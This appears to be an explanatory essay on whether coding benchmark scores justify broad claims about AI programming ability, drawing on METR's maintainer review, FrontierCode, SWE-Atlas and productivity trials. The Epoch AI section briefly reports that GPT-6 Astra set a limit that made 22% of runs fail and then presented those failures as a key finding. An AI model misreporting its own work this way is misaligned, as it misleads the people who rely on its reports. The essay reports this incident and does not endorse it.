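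The same features of a task were associated with failure for models from two companies, which fits the idea of a common factor. But the agents differed in how they succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 changed about as many files as the human programmer in 54% of the tasks it resolved, while the Qwen models changed more than twice as many in roughly 60% to 70% of theirs. The two families used different harnesses, which may explain part of this difference.

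Different tasks may require the same ability. A person who can make a change in one file may be equally good at making it in three. Shayanfar and colleagues did not test whether the ranking of models changes from one benchmark to another, and they say that their axes cannot explain why training on one task fails to help with others. But their results show that a shared label such as "bug fixing" is weak evidence that two benchmarks test the same thing.

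### When a broad label is defensible

The correlations across models are compatible with the results of the training experiments. Among schoolchildren, vocabulary and arithmetic scores tend to rise together, but a child who spends a month memorising word lists will probably improve only at vocabulary. Similarly, a model's SWE-bench score can be a reasonable sign of its wider coding ability until someone trains the model specifically for SWE-bench, which may raise the score without improving the wider ability.

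How developers trained a model therefore affects which claims its score can support. A broad label is easier to defend if the model does well on several kinds of programming task and its developers did not train it narrowly for one of them. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 on generation, completion and repair, so "better at coding" fairly describes the difference, at least for short pieces of Python. Skywork-SWE scored 31 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the model it came from, but got worse at completion and repair. That gain is more accurately described as "better at resolving issues", because "better at coding" would mislead a programmer who wanted help completing functions.

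## Whether a high score predicts useful work

A coding score is most useful to a buyer if it predicts what will happen when people use the model's code. In an open-source project, that depends first on whether the maintainers will merge it. In a study METR published in March 2026, maintainers reviewed patches that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified and rejected many that had passed the hidden tests.

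### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the patches had passed the hidden tests.

The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub without knowing whether a person or a model had written it, and they could accept it or request changes. METR asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones.

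Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. The hidden-test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

This division is exactly right only if all the human patches were good, the reviewers rejected good patches at random, and they never accepted a bad one. Some of the rejected human patches may have had real faults, or the projects' standards may have risen since those patches were merged. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval for the 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, and a raw 34% could correspond to anything from 42% to 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

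The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the hidden-test score with the adjustment (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points below it without. Together, these gaps imply that out of 100 tasks, the models passed the hidden tests on about 58 and the maintainers accepted about 23 patches, or 33 after the adjustment. The maintainers would therefore reject roughly four in ten passing patches by the adjusted figures and six in ten by the raw ones. METR summarizes the rejected share as "roughly half".

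The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest's larger gap could reflect higher standards or a stricter reviewer.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the hidden tests. It checked 27 issues and found only one where a valid patch had failed. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%, and OpenAI's audit found that overly strict tests were fairly common. The real gap may therefore be somewhat smaller than METR's estimate, though strict tests are unlikely to explain all of it.

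### Why the maintainers rejected passing patches

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: the patch did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality, for example wordy or inconsistent with the project's conventions. The first two suggest weak tests, and better tests could catch these problems. The third is a problem of construct underrepresentation, because SWE-bench is not designed to measure code quality.

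The reasons patches fell short varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only fault was poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality. GPT-5 did much worse on quality than the Claude models.

A buyer who chose by the hidden-test score could therefore have picked the wrong model. METR converted both kinds of result into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate.

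| Model | Time horizon by hidden tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first on both measures, but GPT-5 falls from second place to a tie for last. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks and the method has to extrapolate. The order of the middle three models could easily change with more data, but the large difference between the two columns is more reliable.

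Evidence about the trend in this gap is much weaker. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the hidden-test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score. Five models are too few to tell whether the gap is widening.

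### What the study leaves open

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the patch. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write mergeable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. An agent that knew the project's conventions might well have followed them. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that usually run on a pull request, and all the patches came from one harness.

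The study is good evidence that a high pass rate can overstate how much code is ready to merge. However, none of the models is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, so the study cannot show how large the gap is for the leading models of late 2026.

The headline of The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* leaves out the single attempt and the age of the models, and generalizes from patches for three Python projects to all AI-written code. The article states all these limits. It also reports a comment by Joel Becker, one of the study's authors, that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes quickly.

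A sevenfold gap, like the one between 50 and 8 minutes, is about 2.8 doublings. At Becker's pace, models would take between 8 and 17 months to reach the same time horizon by the maintainers' standard that they had already reached by the hidden tests. The models would be more useful by then, but if both measures grow at the same rate, the hidden tests would still overstate the newer models' time horizon sevenfold.

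### How FrontierCode grades a patch

Asking maintainers to review every patch from every new model would be slow and expensive, so FrontierCode records their judgment in advance. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Cognition, which makes the benchmark, also sells an AI programmer called Devin.

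For each task, the maintainer writes a rubric of weighted criteria. Ordinary tests check whether the patch works, and commands check whether the project still builds and meets its formatting rules. A scope check limits which files the patch may touch and how many lines it may change. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail, since a test that passes on broken code has not detected the problem.

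Language models do part of the grading. One adapts the tests to the submission, so that a good solution doesn't fail because it gives a function a different name. For qualities such as readability, a language model scores the patch against a written criterion.

The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero, even if its style is excellent. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. If the blockers carry 70 of a task's 100 points, a patch that passes all of them and earns half of the remaining points scores 85.

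One task, from a C++ project, is to write a function that prints warnings and use it everywhere the program issues one. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The program's output is correct, so a test that only compared output would pass the patch. But if someone later changes where the function sends its text, the first line of these warnings will go to a different place from the rest. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

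That objection is sensible, but in an ordinary review the maintainer could point out the problem and merge the corrected version ten minutes later. FrontierCode, like METR's study, measures whether the first submission is ready to merge. This is a stricter standard than whether the agent can produce mergeable code with some guidance.

### FrontierCode's results

The first version of FrontierCode had three nested sets: the 50 hardest tasks, the 100 hardest, and all 150. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, 34.3% and 51.8% on them. These figures imply that it averaged about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50, so anyone quoting a FrontierCode score should say which set it comes from.

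The software company Hyrax headlined its *FrontierCode* (2026) with the claim that 86.6% of AI pull requests "fail the merge bar". That figure is 100% minus a score of 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, so it covers only those tasks. It is also not a failure rate, because a patch that clears every blocker can still score below 100%. If passing patches earned 80% of the points on average, a score of 13.4% would mean that about 17% of patches had passed.

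Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) introduced larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. It also put more emphasis on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Scores fell sharply, but the size of the drop varied widely.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Fall in points | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
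| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 26.1 | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 22.7 | 24.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 24.6 | 19.3% |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the best result in its comparison. That is 3.6 points above Cognition's figure for Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis lists 132 tasks for this version, so the lead amounts to about five tasks, too few to be confident that it would hold on a new set.

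SWE-2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were less than five points apart on version 1.1 and almost 22 apart on version 2.0. Both versions test whether a maintainer would merge the code, but version 2.0 has larger tasks and less detailed requests. A model's score on the first set of tasks was therefore a poor guide to its score on the second.

### Who checks the graders, and who gains

Lu and colleagues took several steps to make the rubrics reliable. Each task's author tried to earn a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then wrote a valid but unusual one to see whether the rubric would wrongly reject it. The author also had to write four solutions of different quality and confirm that their scores were spread out as intended. A Cognition researcher reviewed every task by hand.

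These checks are more thorough than those for most benchmarks, but the people who built the rubrics also did the checking. The most direct validation would resemble METR's study. Maintainers who hadn't written the rubric would review new patches without seeing the scores, and the researchers would report how often the reviews and scores agreed. The launch post contains no such comparison. Berndt and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to establish how well rubric scores reflect code quality.

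Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but they describe it in two different ways. In one place it is a lower rate of false positives (bad solutions that pass) than SWE-bench Pro's, and in another it is fewer misclassifications of both kinds than "other leading benchmarks". Outsiders cannot settle which description is right because the tasks are private, which protects against contamination but makes the grading hard to check. The research group Epoch AI gives the benchmark the verdict "Not enough info" on its page *FrontierCode 1.1*.

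A human baseline would also help. METR's maintainers accepted 68% of patches that their own projects had merged, so 100% may be an unrealistic standard for people too. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the code the project merged, partly because reviewers found unhandled edge cases in the merged code. The benchmark's standard may therefore be higher than the maintainers' was, and it is unclear what an experienced human contributor would score.

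Cognition makes SWE-2, so it has an interest in the results. Its announcement, *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), opens with the model's 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower price. Further down, it reports that SWE-2 scored 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. A buyer who read only the first paragraph would think the two models were nearly equal.

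Cognition also does business with companies whose models it ranks. Its coding agent, Devin, runs on Claude and GPT-6 Astra. Silas Alberti, who leads Cognition's research and helped write the FrontierCode launch post, praises Claude in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) and GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's launch page for that model.

None of this shows that the scores are biased. Six weeks after promoting SWE-2, Cognition published a harder version of the benchmark, version 2.0, on which SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth among the eight models in the table. SWE-2 still led Kimi K3, the model Cognition had trained it from, by 6.2 points, compared with 5.8 on version 1.1. So the training seems to have brought an improvement that carried over to new tasks, but a smaller one than the comparison with Fable 5.1 suggested.

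### Whether AI saves programmers time

Even a patch that a maintainer would merge may not save anyone time, because a person has to write the request, wait for the answer and check it. METR measured the effect on time directly in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use.

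The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved 20%. The best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified by themselves, which is one reason the result surprised METR.

A simple calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose a task takes *T* minutes by hand, an AI attempt costs *c* minutes of prompting and checking, and the attempt is good enough to use with probability *p*. If the developer starts again by hand after a failure, the expected time with AI is

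*c* + (1 − *p*)*T*

AI saves time only if the time spent prompting and checking (*c*) is less than the model's success rate (*p*) multiplied by the time the task takes without AI (*T*). For a one-hour task and a model that succeeds half the time, prompting and checking must take less than 30 minutes. If only half of those successes are good enough to merge, the limit drops to 15 minutes. METR says, more cautiously, that the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments perhaps makes the slowdown "slightly less surprising".

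The trial measured how fast developers worked with specific tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They knew their projects so well that they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. The result is therefore not a general estimate of how AI affects programmers' work, and it applies even less to newer models.

METR repeated the experiment with later tools and reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of a small slowdown.

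METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because the trial left out some developers and tasks. Some developers would not take part if it meant doing half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the trial missed much of the benefit. Such trials become harder to run as programmers rely more on AI tools.

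### Two tied models at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In the first round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt without help.

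Epoch AI's staff graded the models' work against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this still counts as failing the task, because a manager would send the work back. The remaining 35% may also be the harder part. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

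In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were about level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, but on Epoch AI's own tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

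This shows that two models with the same overall benchmark score can differ considerably at a specific job. The size of the difference is less certain because there are only 11 tasks. If the gap between the models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error would be about 17 points, as large as the gap itself.

The test is also weak evidence about coding in particular, because most of its tasks are not programming. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. The index is not a coding score either. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the overall index by 166 to 164 but trailed on its software engineering part by 164 to 167. A firm that wants help with code should at least check the software engineering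 scores.

Epoch AI's choice of tasks also affects the finding that no model met its standard. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping the tasks that models can do makes them look unready. The remaining tasks help identify what still needs a person, but they can't be used to estimate how much of the organisation's work AI can already do.

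### What a pass rate on small fixes misses

Benchmark scores can also understate what people achieve with a model. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and the move took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude.

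The median human fix in SWE-bench Verified changes four lines. A pass rate on such fixes does not show whether a model can keep a design consistent across half a million lines, or whether one person can direct that much work. It also counts a failed first attempt as zero, while an engineer supervising a rewrite can have the model try again until the program works. A model that gets each piece right only 70% of the time could still finish the rewrite if errors are found quickly.

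Rewriting a program suits AI unusually well because the old version already defines what the new one should do, so the engineer can run both and compare the results. Checking is essential because 535,000 lines in 11 days is nearly 49,000 a day, far more than anyone can read closely. The agents in METR's study had neither a finished program to copy nor someone to tell them what was wrong.

The Bun rewrite is a single success, and Sumner has an interest in it because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. It does not show how often such projects fail or how easy the new code will be to maintain. It also required little of the judgment that FrontierCode is meant to test, because nobody had to work out what the users wanted. Still, a company that wants to move an old program to another language would learn more from a supervised trial on one part of the program than from any of the scores above.

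## How to make the claim match the test

To make a claim about a coding score match the test, the person reporting the score can narrow the wording, or researchers can collect the evidence that a wider claim needs. Narrowing the wording takes much less work.

### Rewriting "Model X leads in coding"

Suppose Model X passes 415 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the next-best model, Model Y, passes 395. The announcement reads, "Model X leads in coding."

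Naming the type of task, as in "Model X leads in resolving reported issues," removes the biggest exaggeration. Adding the language and source of the tasks gives "Model X leads in resolving reported issues in 12 open-source Python projects, with nearly half the issues from Django." A firm with a Java codebase can then see that the result may not apply to it.

The next details to add are the harness and then the grading rule. The grading rule changes "resolving" to "producing patches that passed hidden tests", which is what the evaluators observed. The claim then no longer implies that a maintainer would accept the patches.

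The word "leads" also needs a size and a margin of error. Model X scored 83% and Model Y 79%. If X alone passed 45 tasks and Y alone passed 25, the standard error of the difference is √(70 − 20²/500)/500, or about 1.7 points. With the known faults added, the claim becomes:

> Model X and Model Y each attempted 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects, using mini-SWE-agent. Nearly half the issues came from Django. Model X wrote patches that passed the hidden tests for 83% of the issues, and Model Y did so for 79%. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.7 to 7.3 points. OpenAI found serious faults in 16% of the tasks, and both models may have seen solutions in training.

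This is too long for a headline, but "Model X leads in Python bug fixes" is only two words longer than the original, and the rest can go in a caption. Raykar similarly explains that an agent scoring 25% on SWE-bench Pro passed the tests for a quarter of "a problem set of well-defined issues with pointed requirements". That wording usefully includes how clear the issues are, but it leaves out the languages, the harness and the uncertainty.

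### Evidence for wider claims

Each wider version of the claim needs evidence that the original 500 tasks cannot provide.

| Wider claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| X also does better on new Python issues | Issues from after both models' training, including some from other projects |
| The lead comes from the model and not one harness | The same comparison in several harnesses |
| X's patches are more often ready to merge | Reviews by maintainers who don't know which model wrote each patch |
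| X is better at resolving issues in general | Similar results in other languages and in private codebases |
| X is better at coding | Leads on several kinds of task, chosen to fit a definition of coding, without narrow training for them |
| X leads in coding | The same evidence against every serious competitor |

Berndt and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that would support broad claims: the factor structure of the scores, their stability, and their relation to later outcomes. Public projects already record some outcomes. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 456,000 pull requests that coding agents submitted to 61,000 repositories. Acceptance rates ranged from 35% to 64%, while leading systems had scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The acceptance rates are useful evidence about real work, but they come from different tasks than the benchmark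 scores. People may also give one agent easier work than another, so acceptance rates alone would not show which agent is better.

### Eight recommendations applied to SWE-bench Verified

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and used their findings to make eight recommendations, each with a checklist. Shibaev and colleagues used the checklists to write a three-sentence description of SWE-bench Verified. They call it a benchmark of issue resolution, based on 12 Python repositories, with 46% of its tasks from Django. They add that it does not address contamination, and that people usually report its scores without uncertainty estimates or an analysis of common failures.

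That description covers most of the main problems. Going through all eight recommendations adds some detail, including two that OpenAI largely followed.

| Recommendation | How SWE-bench Verified compares |
|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | The task is clear, but there are no separate scores for finding the fault, diagnosing it and writing the fix |
| Measure only that | Scores also depend on using the harness and sometimes on guessing names that the tests require |
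| Build a representative set of tasks | Developers reviewed every task, but Django dominates, and no issue appears in more than one wording |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | OpenAI explained how it had selected tasks from SWE-bench and compared scores on both sets |
| Prepare for contamination | The tasks and solutions are public, and there is no held-out set |
| Compare models statistically | The sample is large enough to detect big differences, but reports seldom include intervals |
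| Analyse errors | Researchers did so after the release and traced many failures to faulty tests |
| Justify the test's validity | OpenAI explained its purpose and warned that it covers only a narrow part of software engineering |

Evaluators could fix some of these problems without writing new tasks. To separate the skills involved, they could record whether a model edited the right file, then rerun the tasks it failed with the correct file named in the prompt. If the model then succeeds, its main difficulty was probably finding the code.

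Benchmark reports could also give results for each project. Suppose a model passes 90% of the 230 Django tasks and 70% of the tasks in each of the other 11 projects, which supply 270 tasks in total. Its overall score is 79%, but its average across the 12 projects is only 72%. The second figure is a better guide for someone who uses none of these projects, though it is also noisier, because some projects supply very few tasks.

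Contamination is harder to fix once the tasks are public. Bean and colleagues add that a popular benchmark can become a less valid measure even if no model trains on it. Researchers keep the methods that raise the score and drop those that don't, so over time the methods come to suit that test. A held-out set helps only if developers cannot check their scores on it repeatedly.

Bean and colleagues do not expect a benchmark to satisfy every item on their checklist, but they recommend publishing the completed checklist with a reason for each item skipped. That is sensible, but it would be a mistake to judge a benchmark by how many items it satisfies. A benchmark might meet seven recommendations and still be useless for comparing two models if one of them had memorised the answers.

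### No leaderboard without an audit trail

A checklist describes a benchmark, but readers usually see only a model's score. In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed a rule to deal with this: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany the score wherever people publish it and would contain:

- how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed
- which details the tests require without the instructions mentioning them
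- what the makers did to limit leakage of the solutions
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest

The second score could change how two models compare. This example uses two invented models, P and Q, and the 82 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI judged faulty.

| Model | All 500 tasks | 418 tasks with no known fault | 82 faulty tasks |
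|---|---|---|---|
| P | 410 (82.0%) | 375 (89.7%) | 35 (42.7%) |
| Q | 412 (82.4%) | 350 (83.7%) | 62 (75.6%) |

Q is slightly ahead overall, but P is six points ahead on the tasks with no known fault. Q's success on the faulty tasks may come from memorized solutions or from good guesses about what the tests check. Outsiders cannot make this calculation for real models because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published its findings without saying which tasks it had judged faulty.

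OpenAI audited only tasks that its model o3 had struggled with, so the remaining 418 include all the tasks o3 found easy. Nearly every model would score higher on these 418 than on all 500 tasks. It makes sense to compare P and Q on this subset, but not to compare P's 89.7% with another model's score on the full set.

Ganhotra would also apply the rule to companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on its "Expert-SWE (Internal)" test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing the tasks or how it had checked them. Keeping such a test secret protects it from contamination, and publishing its unstated requirements would weaken that protection. An outside auditor could instead examine the tasks and publish only the error rate and the cleaner score.

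An audit trail mainly addresses construct-irrelevant variance. Even if a benchmark of 500 Python issues had perfect tests and no leakage, its score would not show whether a model can build an application.

### Scoring the parts of a coding system

Gorinova and colleagues at the software company Tessl want evaluators to score the parts of a coding system separately. Programmers use a model together with tools, instructions, project documents, tests and reviews. If the whole system fails a task, a single score does not show which part to improve.

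Their best evidence is a set of Terminal-Bench results for Claude Opus 4.6 in nine harnesses. The model scored 79.8% in ForgeCode and 58.0% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. The model was the same throughout, so its ability cannot explain the difference of nearly 22 points.

The harness can determine the ranking among the best systems, where the differences between models are small. *Model or Scaffold* attributed only 8% of the variation in ability on Terminal-Bench 2.0 to the harness, but it covered models of very different strength. Harness makers may also have tuned their products to Terminal-Bench, in which case ForgeCode's advantage would be smaller on other work. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) guarded against such tuning by letting its agents use only 36 of the 89 tasks while improving a system and keeping the other 53 for the final test.

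To test one part of a coding agent, evaluators hold the others constant. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) ran one Qwen model in 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with two attempts each. Because only the harness varied, a change in score too large to be chance points to the harness. Small changes would be hard to detect, because each task is worth two percentage points. Project instructions could be tested the same way, by running the agent with and without them.

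Gorinova and colleagues ask leaderboards to record the exact versions of the model, harness, environment and dataset, and to require at least one comparison per submission in which something other than the model changes. They agree that evaluators should keep testing the complete system, in response to the objection that only the complete system matters to users. Testing its parts is also useful for the same reason that programmers test individual functions as well as whole programs: a test of the whole may not show where a fault lies.

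They also answer the objection that separate tests cost too much by arguing that choosing systems on misleading scores costs more, and that even one additional measure helps. They give no figures for this, though recording version numbers takes almost no effort. A harder problem is that parts interact, as Inkling's lower score in the Pi harness showed, so scores for the parts may not predict how a new combination will perform.

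### Narrower labels or broader tests

Anyone who repeats a score can narrow its label today, which prevents most of the overreading described earlier. But a narrower label adds no information about skills the benchmark didn't test, so a company that wants an agent to write tests learns nothing about that skill from a score correctly labelled "Python bug fixes". Someone has to build a broader test to measure it, and several newer benchmarks partly do this.

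*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) adds three kinds of work: answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, and refactoring. It grades a model's tests by running them on working code and again after disabling the function under test. A good test passes on the working code and fails once the function is disabled. In one task, the disabled function always returned 0, and a test GPT-5.4 had written still passed because it checked a case where 0 was the right answer.

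The refactoring results show why passing tests is not enough. With one common harness, every model would have scored 60% to 80% on the automated tests alone. But a language model also checked the code against written criteria, such as whether the agent had removed code that was no longer needed, and final scores ranged from 10% to 39%.

SWE-Atlas still leaves out security, networking, running software after release, and conversation with the user. Its error bars are also too narrow for judging performance on new tasks, because they treat three attempts at each of 284 tasks as 852 independent results. GPT-5.4's overall score is 43.5%, with a stated margin of 3.3 points, but the true margin could be as large as 5.8 points.

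DeepSWE's tasks cover 91 projects in five languages, according to Berndt and colleagues, so no project can dominate the score as Django does in SWE-bench Verified. Its short task descriptions also leave an agent more to work out. Like SWE-bench, it does not check whether the code is easy to maintain.

Terminal-Bench covers work done around the code. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) gives compiling programs, training models and configuring systems as examples from version 2.0. That version had 89 tasks in 16 categories, an average of fewer than six per category, which is too few to tell whether a model is good at security, for example. The current version is even smaller. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that the tasks in such benchmarks often differ from developers' actual work, and that high scores may not reflect competence at routine tasks.

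Vibe Code Bench tests whether a model can build a complete web application from a description within five hours. Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026) report in *Vibe Code Bench* that Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 were 2.8 points apart on SWE-bench but 42.7 points apart on this benchmark. A buyer who relied on the SWE-bench scores would have missed a large difference in how well the two models build web applications.

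Agreement with human reviewers depends heavily on which AI agent grades the applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the official grader, agreed with the reviewers on 86.4% of steps, close to the 89% to 94% agreement between reviewers. GPT-5.2 agreed with them on only 36.1%. Tran and colleagues list code quality, security and visual design among the things they don't measure. All the applications use the same set of web tools. Every project also starts from scratch, so the benchmark does not test work on an existing product.

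### Why breadth needs a definition

A collection of tests can be large without being broad. Ten benchmarks of Python bug fixes would have thousands of tasks and still cover one kind of work. Benchmark makers need to define coding ability before they can decide what is missing.

Shibaev and colleagues ask four questions to match the claim to the test: which behaviours count as coding for the intended use, which kinds of software the tasks should come from, which task types and languages are necessary, and how to combine the results. They prefer a profile with several scores to a single figure.

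They also draft a list of about 20 kinds of work in eight families, ranging from design and planning to security, performance and maintaining build systems. The list includes checking requirements for contradictions and reviewing another programmer's change, but SWE-Atlas, DeepSWE and Vibe Code Bench include neither task. Two of the researchers wrote the list through discussion, without data, and they urge others not to use it as it stands. It still shows how a definition can be useful, because a benchmark maker can compare a benchmark's tasks with the list and identify what is missing.

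A definition of coding ability can be provisional. Researchers could write one, test many models on the tasks it calls for, and revise it if the scores do not group as expected. For example, if scores on test writing and refactoring were almost perfectly correlated, the benchmark might need only one of them.

In the meantime, Shibaev and colleagues would match the method to the decision:

- Single benchmarks are suitable for quick checks during development.
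- Research on training methods needs a varied suite that can reveal whether an improvement carries over to other tasks.
- For a narrow use, such as work on one company's codebase, people who know the code should judge the results.
- For leading models, they suggest open-ended trials such as programming contests in which organisers assign AI assistants to teams at random.

Assigning assistants to teams at random matters in such a contest because stronger teams might otherwise choose the same one. The organisers would also need many teams, since differences between programmers could easily hide a difference between models.

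### Three objections

Many buyers use benchmark scores, and Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which the scores were a routine part of choosing a model. Buyers can still compare models by one number if its label is narrower, since "83% on Python issues" is as easy to compare as "83% on coding". A buyer who wants one figure for several kinds of work can combine separate scores, weighting each by how much of that work the company does.

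The cost of broad suites is a more serious objection. On Vibe Code Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex cost $11.91 per application, or about $600 for the 50 test applications. Having an AI agent check them would add about $700 at the paper's price for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An AI company can easily afford this, but a student comparing 30 versions of a model probably cannot. Shibaev and colleagues add that few benchmarks are maintained for long, because academics earn more credit for new ones. They propose grants, industry sponsorship, and conference tracks that reward repairs and contamination checks. Sponsorship could create a conflict of interest if the sponsor's models are on the leaderboard. Suites can also be made smaller. Bean and colleagues note that a small, well-chosen set of tasks can be more valid than a large one.

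The field already corrects itself to some extent by replacing weak tests, but this can be slow. SWE-bench appeared in October 2023, and OpenAI released a cleaned-up version, Verified, ten months later. In October 2024, a study reported leaked solutions and weak tests in SWE-bench, from which Verified takes all its tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores 16 months later, in February 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic alone released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

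The correction came too late for anyone who chose a model in 2025. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew its support five months later. Publishing a list of faulty tasks as soon as reviewers find them would be quicker than waiting for a new benchmark, because anyone with a model's task-by-task results could recalculate its old score the same day.
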